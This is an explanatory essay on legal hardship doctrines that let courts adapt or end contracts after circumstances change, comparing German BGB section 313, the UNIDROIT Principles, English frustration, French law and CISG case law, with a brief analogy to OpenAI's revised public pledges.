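# Hardship Doctrines That Adapt a Promise Instead of Ending It

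## Why some legal systems adapt a promise instead of ending it

In contract law, hardship is a change of circumstances after two parties have agreed that fundamentally upsets the contract's equilibrium, the balance between what each party gives and gets, although performance remains possible. Judges in some countries disregard such a change, while judges in others treat the contract as ended in the worst cases. German judges can also adapt the contract, changing some of its terms and keeping the rest in force. So can arbitrators who apply the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, model rules from an intergovernmental institute in Rome.

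A dispute over steam illustrates the choice between adapting a promise and ending it. In 1912 a Berlin landlord leased out business premises and agreed to supply the tenant with industrial steam at prices fixed in the lease. The tenant later used an option to extend the lease to March 1920. By then the First World War had sharply raised the price of coal. According to the landlord, the steam supplied between September 1917 and July 1919 had cost 89,000 marks more than the tenant paid, while the rent was 9,362 marks a year. For the year after the lease expired, the city's rent control officer raised the price of the steam more than tenfold.

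Two Berlin courts held the landlord to the lease. The appeal court reasoned that anyone who signs a long contract without allowing for a war has miscalculated. The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, could have released the landlord altogether, as it had released other parties whom the war had taken by surprise. Instead, it held in *RGZ 100, 129* (1920) that if the landlord's figures were right, the lease should continue and the tenant should pay more for the steam, so that the two sides shared the loss.

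### The binding force of contracts and its old exception

The ordinary rule, *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), supported the lower courts. Roman courts enforced only certain kinds of promise, but medieval church lawyers insisted that all promises bind, according to Lutzi's *Introducing Imprévision into French Contract Law*. English judges stated the rule in its strictest form in *Paradine v Jane* (1647). They held that a party who takes on a duty by contract must make it good whatever accidents follow, because the contract could have provided for them. The modern justification is that people use contracts to plan, as Rösler points out in *Change of Circumstances* (2012), and it is hard to plan around a price that a judge may reopen.

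The UNIDROIT Principles make an exception for hardship, but they too start from the rule that a party must perform as long as it can, even at a heavy loss. The commentary in UNIDROIT's *Chapter 6* gives the example of a carrier that agreed to ship goods at a fixed rate for two years and then asked for five per cent more because a political crisis had pushed up the price of fuel. The carrier is not entitled to the increase.

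French civil judges long refused to allow any exception. In the nineteenth century, the owner of the Canal de Craponne was still paying to maintain the canal while collecting charges fixed in the 1560s, which had become almost worthless. The lower courts raised the charges. In 1876 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overruled them, holding that no judge may use the passage of time to replace terms that the parties freely accepted, however fair the result. Lutzi reports that defenders of the ruling argued that it gave certainty and pushed parties to write their own clauses for changed circumstances, and that judges are badly placed to amend a contract.

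French administrative courts did not follow the civil courts' rule. In 1916 they granted extra payment to the gas company that supplied Bordeaux, and commentators usually explain the difference by the public's need for the service to continue. The civil rule changed only in 2016, when the French government added Article 1195 to the Civil Code, which Lutzi calls conceptually similar to the German provision.

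The exception is nearly as old as the rule. Medieval church lawyers also read into promises an unspoken condition that circumstances would stay the same, *rebus sic stantibus*. Legislators wrote versions of it into the Bavarian code of 1756 and the Prussian code of 1794. It later lost favour because critics found it vague and nineteenth-century liberals held that the terms the parties had declared in their contract were their law, which no court should alter. The condition survived mainly in treaties between states, and Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains a form of it.

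The drafters of the German Civil Code, the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* or BGB, knew the old exception but did not adopt it as a general rule. They also rejected a proposal by the jurist Bernhard Windscheid, who had sat on their first commission. Windscheid wanted to give legal weight to an assumption behind one party's promise if the other party could perceive it, but the drafters preferred certainty. The code came into force in 1900, fourteen years before the First World War.

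### Hardship, impossibility and frustration

If a hired ship sinks, nobody can hand it over, and the only question left is who bears the loss. Horn (1985), in *Changes in Circumstances and the Revision of Contracts in Some European Laws*, contrasts such cases with that of a trader who has sold Sudanese peanuts and then finds the Suez Canal closed. The trader can still ship the peanuts around the Cape, but at several times the freight, so this is hardship rather than impossibility. Force majeure, a French term common in commercial contracts, covers cases like the sunken ship. Under Article 7.1.7 of the Principles (UNIDROIT, 2016), it excuses a party that fails to perform because of an impediment beyond its control that it could not reasonably have taken into account or overcome. A party therefore pleads force majeure to escape liability for not performing, and hardship to get terms on which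 it can go on performing. When an event qualifies as both, the Principles let the affected party choose which to plead.

German lawyers illustrate the boundary between hardship and cases where the seller may refuse to deliver with a ring that falls into a lake before delivery. The ring could be recovered, but draining the lake and searching the mud would cost far more than it is worth to the buyer, so the seller may refuse. Rösler (2007), in *Hardship in German Codified Private Law*, contrasts this with a sharp rise in the price of oil. The seller's costs go up, but delivery isn't wasteful because the oil's value to the buyer, who would have to pay the new price anywhere else, rises too. Any complaint the seller has is that the exchange has become grossly unfair, and only a hardship doctrine deals with that.

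English judges handle both problems with a single doctrine, frustration. It began in 1863 with a case about a music hall that burned down before a concert, and in 1903 the Court of Appeal extended it to a room hired to watch a coronation procession that did not take place on the planned day. Judges apply it narrowly, and the peanut seller got no relief. When frustration applies, the contract ends at once for both sides. A 1943 statute allows a judge to divide money already paid and expenses already incurred between the parties, but no judge may continue the contract on new terms. Lutzi suspects that this all-or-nothing remedy is one of the main reasons English courts so seldom find a contract frustrated. That seems plausible, because judges have good reason to avoid finding frustration when the only result can be to end the contract.

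### How German courts came to adapt contracts

Early in the war, the Reichsgericht was as strict as its French counterpart. In May 1915, its Third Division held that judges could not change contracts to ease the hardships of war. Inflation gradually weakened that position. According to Rösler's figures, German prices were 35 times their pre-war level by the end of 1921 and 1,475 times that level a year later.

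The judges first extended an existing rule. The BGB released debtors whose performance had become impossible, and the judges began to also release debtors whom performance would have ruined, calling this "economic impossibility". This helped parties who wanted to end the contract, but not the Berlin landlord, who was asking for a higher price while the lease continued.

In the steam case of September 1920, the Third Division withdrew its 1915 statement, saying that the experience of the war and its aftermath had made it outdated. It argued mainly that if the code's provisions on good faith and impossibility could justify dissolving a whole contract, they could all the more justify changing one clause of a contract that both parties wanted to keep. To prevent abuse, the judges required that both parties wish to continue, that the upheaval be of the exceptional kind the war had brought, and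 that the court not shift the entire loss onto the other party.

Another division of the Reichsgericht criticized the ruin test directly in *RGZ 103, 177* (1921, misdated 1931 in the English translation), a case about ten tons of iron wire. Under that test, a rich seller would have to deliver while a poor seller with an identical contract would not. Debtors also ordinarily stay bound even when their debts bankrupt them. The judges instead considered whether the exchange was still roughly equal in value, as both sides had intended. A buyer who insists on delivery after events have destroyed that equality acts against good faith.

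The judges still lacked a general account of which changes count. Paul Oertmann, a law professor, supplied one in a 1921 book. Oertmann argued that the parties' willingness to contract rests on assumptions about present or future circumstances. An assumption belongs to this basis of the contract (*Geschäftsgrundlage*) if both parties share it, or if one party reveals it and the other sees its importance and does not object. A private motive does not qualify, and neither does anything the parties made an express term, since the contract itself then governs it.

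The Reichsgericht adopted the idea within months. In May 1919, a partner in a spinning mill agreed to sell a share in the business at a price based on a valuation of 300,000 marks. After the currency collapsed, the buyer demanded the share on the old terms. The appeal court in Dresden sided with the buyer, warning that any other result would bring lawlessness into contracts. In *RGZ 103, 328* (1922), the Reichsgericht answered that the defence only needed limits. It sent the case back for a decision on whether the parties had based their deal on a continuing balance between the value of the share and its price.

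The Second Division, which decided the mill case, disagreed with the Third about the remedy, though. It denied that judges had any general power to rewrite a contract. Instead, the seller had to ask the buyer to pay more, and would be released only if the buyer refused. This left the buyer to choose between adapting the contract and ending it. Lutzi reads the judgment as denying courts the power to adapt contracts themselves. Rösler reads it as allowing them to do so, but its wording is narrower than that. By 1953 the Bundesgerichtshof, which succeeded the Reichsgericht after the Second World War, had settled that judges could adapt contracts.

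Over the following decades, German courts applied the doctrine to cases arising from the Berlin blockade and reunification, and to smaller surprises, such as the soil under a building site and a footballer's part in a match-fixing scandal. In 2002 the legislature added it to the BGB as section 313. A party may demand adaptation when the basis of the contract has changed so seriously that nobody could reasonably expect that party to keep to the old terms, with termination available as a fallback.

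Rösler favours adaptation because it stays as faithful to the contract as the new situation permits, whereas termination leaves the parties to unwind what they have already done and may give one of them a windfall from the market. Horn is more cautious, because courts exist to decide disputes according to law and cannot weigh everything the parties would weigh in planning their own future dealings. A judge can raise a price, but Horn doubts that a court can write the new contract at all where the problem is "not just a change in price or similar measurable adjustment". This objection is strong, especially for promises about how someone will run an organisation.

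### The UNIDROIT Principles

No legislature enacted the other main text. UNIDROIT, the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law, set up a large working group in 1980 under the Italian law professor Michael Joachim Bonell. Max-EuP's *UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts (PICC)* (2012) describes the fourteen years of drafting that followed. The members were independent experts from the major legal systems, and UNIDROIT published their work in 1994 as a "restatement" of international contract law. It consists of numbered articles, each with official comments and short invented cases.

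New editions followed in 2004, 2010 and 2016. The 2016 edition, the current one, has 211 articles, compared with 120 in the first. It was intended to serve long-term contracts better, but only six provisions were amended, and the three articles on hardship (6.2.1 to 6.2.3) were left unchanged. The working group had also proposed a right to terminate a contract for a compelling reason. According to UNIDROIT's overview of the edition, its Governing Council left out that right and adopted the rest of the package.

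The Principles are not law in any country. In the introduction to the first edition, UNIDROIT (1994) called them "not a binding instrument", since governments had not endorsed them, and said that their acceptance would depend on their persuasive authority. They govern a contract when the parties choose them. An arbitral tribunal or court may also apply them when the parties have chosen no law or only "general principles of law", and may use them to interpret national law or fill gaps in it. Mandatory rules of national law still prevail over them.

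The UNIDROIT Principles are not binding, but they have influenced national law. UNIDROIT (2020), in a note on contracts disrupted by the COVID-19 pandemic, lists Russia, France, Argentina, Estonia, Lithuania and Brazil among the countries whose codes have adopted the Principles' articles on force majeure and hardship with few or no changes. China adopted only the force majeure article.

Both texts concern contracts, and no court has applied either to a public pledge by an AI company, so applying them here is an analogy. OpenAI pledged that a nonprofit would control it, that it would cap its investors' returns, and that it would share its work openly. It later changed course on all three. For each pledge, a judge in the German tradition would ask whether circumstances had upset the original terms and, if so, what smallest change would have made the promise workable again.

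## Testing whether the change is serious enough

Article 6.2.1 of the UNIDROIT Principles denied the carrier its five per cent increase. UNIDROIT's commentary applies the rule even when performance has become meaningless for a party.

Article 6.2.2 defines the exception for hardship. Events must have fundamentally altered the equilibrium of the contract, either by raising the cost of what a party has to do or by lowering the value of what it receives. Four further conditions apply:

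- The events happened, or the disadvantaged party learned of them, after the parties agreed.
- That party could not reasonably have taken them into account when it agreed.
- They were beyond its control.
- It had not assumed the risk of them.

A party that fails any one of these has no claim to hardship, however large its loss.

Under section 313(1) of the BGB, a judge must find that circumstances forming the basis of the contract changed seriously after the parties agreed. (Thomas and Dannemann's English version of the *German Civil Code* uses "materially", but the German word, *schwerwiegend*, is stronger.) The judge must also find that the parties would have made a different contract, or none, if they had foreseen the change, and that it would be unreasonable to hold the disadvantaged party to the unaltered terms. What is reasonable depends on all the circumstances, particularly how the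 contract or a statute allocates the risk.

The two tests treat foresight differently. Under the Principles, a judge or arbitrator considers what the disadvantaged party could have taken into account. A German judge also has to decide what both parties would have agreed if they had known what was coming. Section 313 is also a last resort. According to a teaching outline from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, *Störung der Geschäftsgrundlage/ Wegfall der Geschäftsgrundlage, §313 BGB*, the contract's own terms, more specific statutes, and the ordinary rules on impossible, late or defective performance all take priority over it.

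### How large the change must be

A rise in cost usually hurts the party that supplies goods or services. UNIDROIT's commentary mentions a dramatic rise in the price of raw materials and new safety regulations that make production far more expensive. A fall in value can hurt either side. Inflation may reduce the real value of the price a seller has yet to receive, or a government may ban building on land that a buyer acquired for that purpose.

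The fall in value must be objectively measurable, so a buyer who has merely changed its mind about the goods cannot plead hardship. A party can complain that its purpose has failed only if the other party knew or ought to have known of that purpose. Oertmann made much the same distinction in 1921 between a shared basis and a private motive.

UNIDROIT illustrates a total loss of value with a dealer in East Germany who ordered electronic goods from another socialist country in September 1989, for delivery in December 1990. By November 1990 Germany had reunified, the East German market had opened to the world, and nobody wanted the goods. The dealer may plead hardship unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. The same applies to a seller whose price is in a currency that loses about 80 per cent of its value a month after the sale, and to a waste disposal company that promises storage at a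 fixed price per ton before its government sets prices ten times higher.

The current illustrations contain no figure between the carrier's five per cent and the equivalent of a 400 per cent price rise. The higher figure comes from the currency that has lost 80 per cent of its value, because the seller would need five times as many units of it to be as well off as before.

### The dispute over a percentage

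The first edition of the UNIDROIT Principles, published in 1994, advised that where performances could be measured precisely in money, a change of 50 per cent or more in their cost or value was likely to be fundamental. In one of its illustrations, the price of a builder's imported machinery had risen by more than 50 per cent.

UNIDROIT's *Consolidated Edition of Part I and Part II of the Principles* (2003), a secretariat memorandum for the working group, suggested deleting the sentence containing the percentage figure because legal writers had criticised the figure as too low and "in any event rather arbitrary". The 2004 and later editions give no percentage and say only that the builder's costs increase "dramatically".

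The old figure also had an arithmetical flaw, because a 50 per cent rise in costs and a 50 per cent fall in the value of a payment counted as equally serious. If prices double, money buys half as much, so a 50 per cent fall in value matches a 100 per cent rise in costs. A 50 per cent rise in costs matches a fall in value of only a third.

Schwenzer and Muñoz, in *Duty to renegotiate and contract adaptation in case of hardship* (2019), approve of the deletion because so much depends on the individual case, but they add that some benchmark is needed for legal certainty. The best-known proposal is in Christoph Brunner's 2008 book comparing national laws, which suggests 100 per cent as a rule of thumb for standard situations. Schwenzer and Muñoz think this suits domestic markets better than international ones, where prices swing more widely and traders can insist on a clause covering those swings.

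Most of the case law they rely on applies a different text, the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) of 1980. Its Article 79 frees a party from damages when an impediment beyond that party's control prevents performance. The article does not mention hardship, but most courts and scholars now accept that it can cover hardship. According to Schwenzer and Muñoz, most courts and tribunals that considered the point refused relief even when prices had moved by more than 100 per cent. Eckardt, Magnus and Piltz (2020), in *Art. 79 CISG in der internationalen Rechtsprechung*, describe a case in which the judges found a sudden swing of 50 per cent foreseeable in a long-term supply contract, and expected experienced international merchants to protect themselves with guarantees or revision clauses. A Belgian judgment of 2009, however, allowed a seller to seek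 renegotiation after the price of steel rose by about 70 per cent.

The Oberlandesgericht Hamburg refused relief in the *Iron molybdenum case* (1997). In October 1994 a German company agreed to sell a British buyer about 18 tonnes of Chinese iron-molybdenum at $9.70 per kilogram of molybdenum. Eight days later the seller asked for $10.50 because its supplier had raised the price, and the buyer refused. The seller never delivered. In January 1995 the buyer bought a replacement at $30 and sued for the difference.

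The appeal court upheld an award of $218,840. It held that a seller bears the risk of obtaining the goods, even at a considerable loss, as long as the market offers a replacement. The price had tripled, but the judges set a very high limit on what a party must bear in a trade with a "very speculative aspect."

Schwenzer and Muñoz put the rise at 300 per cent, but the prices in the judgment show that it was about 210 per cent, as the price roughly tripled from $9.70 to $30. The case is weaker evidence about hardship than either percentage suggests, because the seller wanted to escape damages, not to continue at an adapted price, and its main defence was that its supplier had let it down. It had also promised a single delivery within weeks, whereas hardship normally concerns contracts that run for years.

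When there is no fixed percentage, a judge has to look at the trade. Schwenzer and Muñoz list the length of the contract and the usual profit margin among the relevant factors. Margins matter because a trader who buys at 95 and sells at 100 starts to lose money once its costs rise by little more than five per cent, while a manufacturer with a wide margin can absorb a far larger increase.

The threshold may reportedly be lower for a party facing financial ruin. This is hard to reconcile with the Reichsgericht's objection in the iron wire case that a rich seller and a poor seller with identical contracts should get the same outcome.

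A more promising method, which Schwenzer and Muñoz trace to the American contract scholar Melvin Eisenberg, is to look at how far the price moved over a reasonable period before the contract. A doubling may be ordinary in one market and unheard of in another, and a judge can tell which from the price history but not from a single percentage.

### Changes that came before the contract

A party cannot plead hardship over an event it knew about when it signed, because it could have bargained over that event then. But under Article 6.2.2(a), an event that happened before signing can still count if the disadvantaged party learned of it only afterward.

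Schwenzer and Muñoz cite Ewan McKendrick, who would require the imbalance to arise after the contract is made and leave earlier events to the law of mistake. They argue that, under the CISG, the same rule should cover both earlier and later events. It can be hard to establish whether a producer's costs rose shortly before or shortly after the contract was signed, and the outcome should not depend on it.

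German law covers earlier events in section 313(2). If essential assumptions that became the basis of the contract turn out to be false, a judge treats this like a change of circumstances. *Wegfall der Geschäftsgrundlage*, a set of teaching notes by Becker, gives an example, citing the Reichsgericht's reports. In Moscow in 1920, one man lent another 30,000 roubles. Both believed a rouble was worth 25 pfennigs, so the borrower signed a note for 7,500 marks. The true rate was one pfennig, so the borrower had received the equivalent of 300 marks and had promised to repay 25 times as much.

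Nothing had changed after the loan. Rüfner (2008) explains in *Einführung in das Zivilrecht II* that in such cases the parties share a mistaken belief about the circumstances from the start. A mistake by the borrower alone would not normally have been enough.

The borrower might do worse under the Principles. He satisfies Article 6.2.2(a) because he learned the true rate only later, but he would also have to show that he could not reasonably have taken it into account. If he could have looked the rate up, he would probably fail. Section 313(2) has no such condition, but a German judge could consider the same point when deciding who should bear the risk of the error.

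### What the party could have foreseen or prevented

Article 6.2.2(b) requires that the disadvantaged party could not reasonably have taken the event into account when the contract was concluded. The event need not have been unimaginable, since anyone can imagine a war or a currency crisis. UNIDROIT explains the condition with two examples.

In one example, a seller promises crude oil at a fixed price for five years despite acute political tensions in the region. Two years later, war breaks out in neighbouring countries and oil prices soar. The seller cannot plead hardship, because such a rise was foreseeable. In another example, a currency that had been slipping slowly before the contract loses 80 per cent of its value. The seller may plead hardship, because nobody could have foreseen such a dramatic acceleration. When a change begins before the contract, the disadvantaged party must therefore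 show that it accelerated dramatically afterwards.

The distinction is less clear than it looks, because both sellers had a warning and both saw something far worse than it suggested. The most likely explanation is that acute tensions in an oil region are a direct warning of a war and a price shock, whereas a slow depreciation suggests only that it will continue slowly. Schwenzer and Muñoz justify the condition by arguing that a prudent party who could foresee the event would insist on a clause to deal with it, so one may assume that a party who did not insist took the risk. On that reasoning, most courts and tribunals applying the CISG treat ordinary price movements as foreseeable.

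UNIDROIT requires the events to be beyond the disadvantaged party's control, and its comment adds little to this. A manufacturer whose costs double because it closed its own cheaper plant would not meet this condition. Schwenzer and Muñoz add that the party must be unable to overcome the event by reasonable means. A seller may have to find another supplier or another route for the goods, as long as the extra cost stays below the threshold for hardship. Section 313 has no separate condition about control, but a judge can consider a party's own part in the change as one of the circumstances of the case.

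### Whether the party had taken the risk

A party can assume a risk without saying so. UNIDROIT's example is an insurer whose shipping policies cover war and civil insurrection. When both break out in three countries at once, the insurer asks its customers for a higher premium. It is not entitled to one, because it already assumed that risk under the policies. Similarly, a party to a speculative deal accepts some risk, even if it did not fully understand how much.

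German judges give great weight to whether the contract or a statute had already allocated the risk. National Law Review's *Contract Adjustment In The Event Of Inflation And Crises* (2025), a guide for businesses, reports that many requests under section 313 fail for this reason. A supplier that agrees to a fixed price normally bears any rise in the cost of its materials. A buyer or borrower normally bears the risk that it will have no use for what it receives. If a toolmaker borrows money to expand and demand for its tools then collapses, it still owes the loan on the agreed terms. A clause that already provides for the event also leaves little or no room to apply section 313.

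Parties allocate risks of a certain size and kind. In UNIDROIT's illustrations, the waste company may plead hardship despite its fixed price, because a fixed price covers the changes that the parties could expect in their trade, but not necessarily a tenfold increase by government order. The East German dealer may also plead hardship after losing the market for what it was buying, because a buyer takes the chance that its customers will lose interest, but does not necessarily accept the disappearance of the economic system in which it trades. *National Law Review* makes the same distinction for Germany, where a crisis justifies adaptation only if it goes beyond the typical risk of the contract.

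This also explains why there is so little agreement on a percentage. The Hamburg judges assessed a tripled price by what a seller in that trade had agreed to bear, not against a general scale. The same increase could be hardship for a supplier in a stable market, and a much smaller one could be enough if the parties had plainly relied on a steady price.

### Relief for performance still owed

A party that meets every condition can get relief only for what it still had to do or receive when the change came. Once it has performed, a later change in costs or values does not entitle it to reopen the exchange. In UNIDROIT's example, the waste company had signed for four years and the tenfold increase came after two, so it may plead hardship only for the remaining two.

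The relevant date is when the change occurred, not when a court hears the case. The Berlin landlord had already supplied the steam it was claiming for by the time the Reichsgericht ruled, but it still owed much of that steam when the price of coal rose, so this limit alone would not have defeated the claim. Section 313 contains no equivalent sentence.

The limit also explains why hardship rarely matters in a simple sale, where both sides have usually performed before circumstances can change much. UNIDROIT does not exclude such sales, but expects hardship to apply mainly where at least one party has to perform over time.

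## Asking for renegotiation while still keeping the promise

Meeting the test for hardship does not by itself change what a party owes. Under Article 6.2.3 of the UNIDROIT Principles, the disadvantaged party has to take the matter to the other side first. The first three paragraphs of the article set out the procedure:

- The disadvantaged party asks for renegotiation without undue delay.
- It states its grounds in the request.
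- It goes on performing while the parties talk.
- If they reach no agreement within a reasonable time, either of them may go to court or to arbitration.

Only at that point can a judge or arbitrator adapt the contract or end it.

### Making the request

UNIDROIT illustrates the request with the builder whose imported machinery became far more expensive. The builder has agreed a lump sum with a government agency, and the currency in which the agency pays unexpectedly loses value. The builder may ask for a higher price. It may not ask if the contract has a clause tying the price to the cost of materials and labour, because the parties have settled in advance how to adapt. Even with such a clause, the builder may ask if its costs rise because of new safety regulations that the clause does not cover.

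The builder should ask as soon as it can. It has longer when circumstances change gradually, because no one can say exactly when a slow rise in costs became hardship. A late request does not forfeit the right to renegotiate, but a judge may consider the delay when deciding whether there was hardship and what its consequences should be. This is sensible, because a party that carried on for a year without complaint could probably bear the terms.

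The other party needs to know the reasons for a renegotiation request to judge whether it is justified. UNIDROIT treats a request that states no reasons like a late one, unless the reasons are too obvious to need stating.

A request to renegotiate also needs someone to receive it. Identifying the recipient is simple between a builder and a government agency but much harder when the promise was made to the public. This is one reason OpenAI's talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware are interesting.

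A party that pleads hardship without having asked for renegotiation can still be ordered to pay damages, as happened in a 2006 arbitral award made in Mexico. According to Schwenzer and Muñoz, the party was in breach and pleaded hardship as a defence, but had not sought renegotiation, adaptation or termination. The tribunal held that Article 6.2.3 offered only those remedies, and ordered the party to pay without deciding whether there had been any hardship. Schwenzer and Muñoz think the tribunal misunderstood the article. But the award fits the text, since the Principles put the excuse from damages in the article on force majeure, not in the articles on hardship.

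### Performing during the talks

Under Article 6.2.3(2) of the UNIDROIT Principles, a request for renegotiation does not in itself entitle the disadvantaged party to withhold performance. UNIDROIT justifies this rule by the exceptional character of hardship and the risk of abuse. When the request arrives, nobody has yet established that hardship exists. If asking were enough to suspend the duty to perform, any supplier losing money on a contract could stop deliveries by sending a letter, and the customer would have to bargain while its factory stood idle.

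UNIDROIT allows a party that has asked for renegotiation to withhold performance only in "extraordinary circumstances", and gives one narrow example. A builder is putting up a plant when the government adopts safety regulations that require extra apparatus. The builder may pause for as long as it needs to comply with the regulations, and may hold back the extra apparatus until the customer agrees on a price for it. Neither exception takes much away from the original promise, because the new law forces the pause and the builder never agreed to supply the extra apparatus at the old price.

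Schwenzer and Muñoz read the paragraph less strictly. In their view, the request does not excuse a party from performing, but the events behind it may, and no court should order performance on the original terms while the gross imbalance lasts. A party that withholds performance on this reading takes a considerable risk, because it will have broken the contract if the judge later finds no hardship.

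Deliveries made after the change do not defeat the claim, but performing silently is risky. Schwenzer and Muñoz point out that a judge may presume that the burden never reached the threshold. They would find an implied change to the contract if the other party gave an assurance that it would renegotiate later, or set the extra cost off against future deliveries. The safest course is to request renegotiation before delivering and to state with each delivery that the old price remains in dispute.

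### Negotiating in good faith

Article 6.2.3 entitles the disadvantaged party only to ask for renegotiation, and it does not mention good faith. The duty to respond constructively comes from two general articles of the Principles, on good faith and fair dealing (1.7) and on co-operation between the parties (5.1.3). UNIDROIT derives obligations for both sides from these articles. The party asking must honestly believe that there is hardship and must not ask as "a purely tactical manoeuvre". Both parties must supply the necessary information and must not obstruct the renegotiation.

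Trans-Lex's *Duty to renegotiate* (2016), an entry in the University of Cologne's online collection of principles of international commercial law, gives a much longer list of duties. Each side should make concrete proposals with reasons, reply promptly to the other's offers, and bring in experts when the matter is complex. Neither should reopen parts of the contract that the change has not affected or, except in an emergency, present the other with a fait accompli during the talks.

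How much each party must do depends on the situation. A party with better technical knowledge has to contribute more of the proposals, and a party has to do less if the other side does nothing. Vague declarations of willingness become less acceptable as the talks go on. But the duty to renegotiate requires only best efforts, so a party that has tried seriously may still refuse to agree.

The Principles set no deadline for the talks. How long a party must wait before going to court depends on how complicated the issues are. In UNIDROIT's example, a country bans alcohol two years into a three-year contract to import beer. The importer asks for new terms at once, and the exporter concedes that there is hardship but rejects the terms. The importer goes to court after a month of fruitless discussion. A month was probably long enough because the parties already agreed that there was hardship and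 disputed only the new terms.

### When the other party refuses to talk

Pédamon and Chuah (2013) observe in *Hardship in Transnational Commercial Contract* that most international sets of rules require the parties to renegotiate, allow a court to adapt the contract, or do both. The rules differ most over what happens to a party that refuses to negotiate. The hardship articles of the UNIDROIT Principles set no specific penalty for refusing, and the other party's remedy is to go to court about the contract itself.

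The Principles of European Contract Law, model rules that scholars completed around the turn of the century, go further. Article 6:111 requires both parties to negotiate. If either party, contrary to good faith and fair dealing, refuses to negotiate or breaks off the talks, a court may award damages for the resulting loss.

The Draft Common Frame of Reference, a later set of model rules, rejects such a duty. According to Schwenzer and Muñoz, it accepts the criticism that bad faith in negotiations is too difficult to establish. Instead, a party that wants a court to release it from the old terms must first have tried to negotiate new ones, but the other party owes no damages for refusing to negotiate. This rule is much easier to apply, because a judge can look at what the applicant proposed without working out why the other side refused.

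Trans-Lex takes a middle position. Failure to agree is not a breach, and a party is liable in damages only for a gross breach in bad faith, such as deliberate obstruction, unjustified delay, or rejecting proposals for reasons that plainly have nothing to do with business.

### The German duty to co-operate

Section 313 of the BGB does not mention negotiation. In 2007, Rösler concluded that German law imposed no duty to renegotiate, and he approved of this. He argued that the parties will look for something cheaper than a lawsuit anyway, and that a judge can suggest it if they have not. A few German scholars disagreed, and in 2011 the Bundesgerichtshof largely agreed with them.

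The case, *Störung der Geschäftsgrundlage* (2011), concerned an exchange of land. In November 2008 a town gave a landowner a plot of 28,699 square metres. In return, the town was to receive an unsurveyed area that the contract marked on a plan and described as "about" the same size. Surveyors found that the marked area was only 18,632 square metres, 35 per cent less. The town asked the landowner to adapt the contract. The landowner neither accepted the town's proposal nor made a counterproposal, so in January 2010 the town declared its withdrawal from the contract and sued to get its plot back.

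The judges held that both parties had based the exchange on the assumption that the plots were roughly equal. The town had probably made the error itself when it drew the plan, but that did not bar its claim. They also held that a party that benefits from the disturbance of a contract's basis must help to adapt the contract, and may have to pay damages if it refuses. The landowner had to pay €1,761.08 for the lawyers the town had hired after getting no answer.

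German critics of a duty to renegotiate had objected that no court can force anyone to negotiate. The judges answered that the right to an adaptation and the duty to co-operate in it are two sides of the same right. The disadvantaged party can draft the new terms and sue for the other party's consent to them, or sue directly for whatever it would receive under those terms, so a court never has to force anyone to negotiate.

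The refusal did not give the town a right to withdraw. Under section 313(3), a party can withdraw only if adaptation is impossible or unreasonable, and the town could have sued for an adaptation. The judges allowed an exception where a party would otherwise have to continue for a time on intolerable terms and suffer further losses, citing a 1968 building case. The town still recovered its plot, because the landowner had denied throughout the lawsuit that the town had any claim but had never argued that undoing the exchange would be the wrong remedy if it did have one. Since the landowner had a duty to co-operate, the judges took its silence on the remedy as consent.

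In 2019, Schwenzer and Muñoz still described the prevailing German view as imposing no duty to renegotiate. The works they cite for this date from 2002 and 2007, and the 2011 judgment makes the description hard to defend. German law does not require the parties to negotiate before they go to court, but a party that ignores a justified request to renegotiate does so at its own expense.

### The Belgian steel case

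The best-known decision on a refusal to renegotiate is the Belgian Supreme Court's *Scafom International BV v. Lorraine Tubes S.A.S* (2009). Scafom, a Dutch company, had agreed to buy steel tubes for making scaffolding from a French seller that later became part of Lorraine Tubes. The contracts fixed the price and the date and place of delivery (Veneziano, 2010). After they were signed, the price of steel rose unforeseeably by about 70 per cent. The seller asked for a higher price, and Scafom refused to renegotiate.

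A Belgian judge ordered the seller to deliver. Lexgo's *Hardship accepted under the CISG* reports that the court of appeal in Antwerp then applied French law and held that good faith gave the parties a right to renegotiate in such circumstances. The court found that the buyer had broken the contract by refusing to renegotiate and owed the seller compensation.

The buyer appealed, and the Supreme Court recognized the right to renegotiate on different grounds. It held that the United Nations sales convention (CISG) governed the matter, so French law did not apply. The court accepted that Article 79 of the convention can cover hardship, but treated the lack of any remedy beyond exemption from damages as a gap. Article 7(2) requires courts to fill such gaps from the convention's general principles. The court found those principles in the UNIDROIT Principles, among other places, and concluded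 that a party facing a fundamental disturbance of the contract's equilibrium may claim renegotiation.

*A Case Analysis of Scafom International BV v Lorraine Tubes S.A.S* (Dai, 2016) calls the judgment controversial. The governments that signed the convention in 1980 could hardly have intended to adopt hardship articles that UNIDROIT published fourteen years later. The CISG Advisory Council, a private group of scholars who publish opinions on how to read the convention, rejected the Belgian approach in 2020. In its view, the convention does cover hardship, but the parties have no duty to renegotiate, and no court or tribunal may adapt the contract or end it. A party in hardship must still notify the other within a reasonable time, or pay for the loss its silence causes.

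The council's opinion carries less independent weight than it might seem to, because Schwenzer is a former chair of the council and the opinion closely follows the position that she and Muñoz had published the year before. *Elephant in the Room*, an article in the *European Business Law Review*, explains the opinion mainly by the wish to keep judges from resorting to their national laws. That reason concerns the uniformity of one convention and does not show that renegotiation is a bad rule in general.

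### The case against a duty to renegotiate

Schwenzer and Muñoz make a general argument against a duty to renegotiate. They concede that renegotiation leaves the result in the parties' hands and preserves the contract, but they argue that it depends on willingness and trust, which no law can compel. A duty without a penalty would be merely advice, and imposing a penalty would require judges to tell bad faith from hard bargaining in complicated commercial disputes. They also reject the precondition in the Draft Common Frame of Reference, since traders need quick answers and have usually talked before anyone sues.

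The main argument is that parties have good reasons to renegotiate even when they have no duty to. In one example, a seller promises goods for 100, its costs then rise to 200, and it tells the buyer that it cannot deliver at the old price.

- If both refuse to renegotiate, each risks about 100. The buyer may have to pay 200 elsewhere and, if a judge accepts the plea of hardship, recover nothing. If the judge rejects the plea, the seller must pay the buyer the difference of 100.
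- If the seller offers to deliver for 150 and the buyer refuses, the buyer may recover only 50. A party that claims damages must take reasonable steps to limit its loss, and accepting the offer would have halved it. This may not apply to a buyer that had already resold the goods at a fixed price.
- If the buyer offers 150 and the seller refuses, the plea of hardship will probably fail, because the offer has removed much of the imbalance. The seller may then owe the full 100.

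So each side has a motive to settle at around 150.

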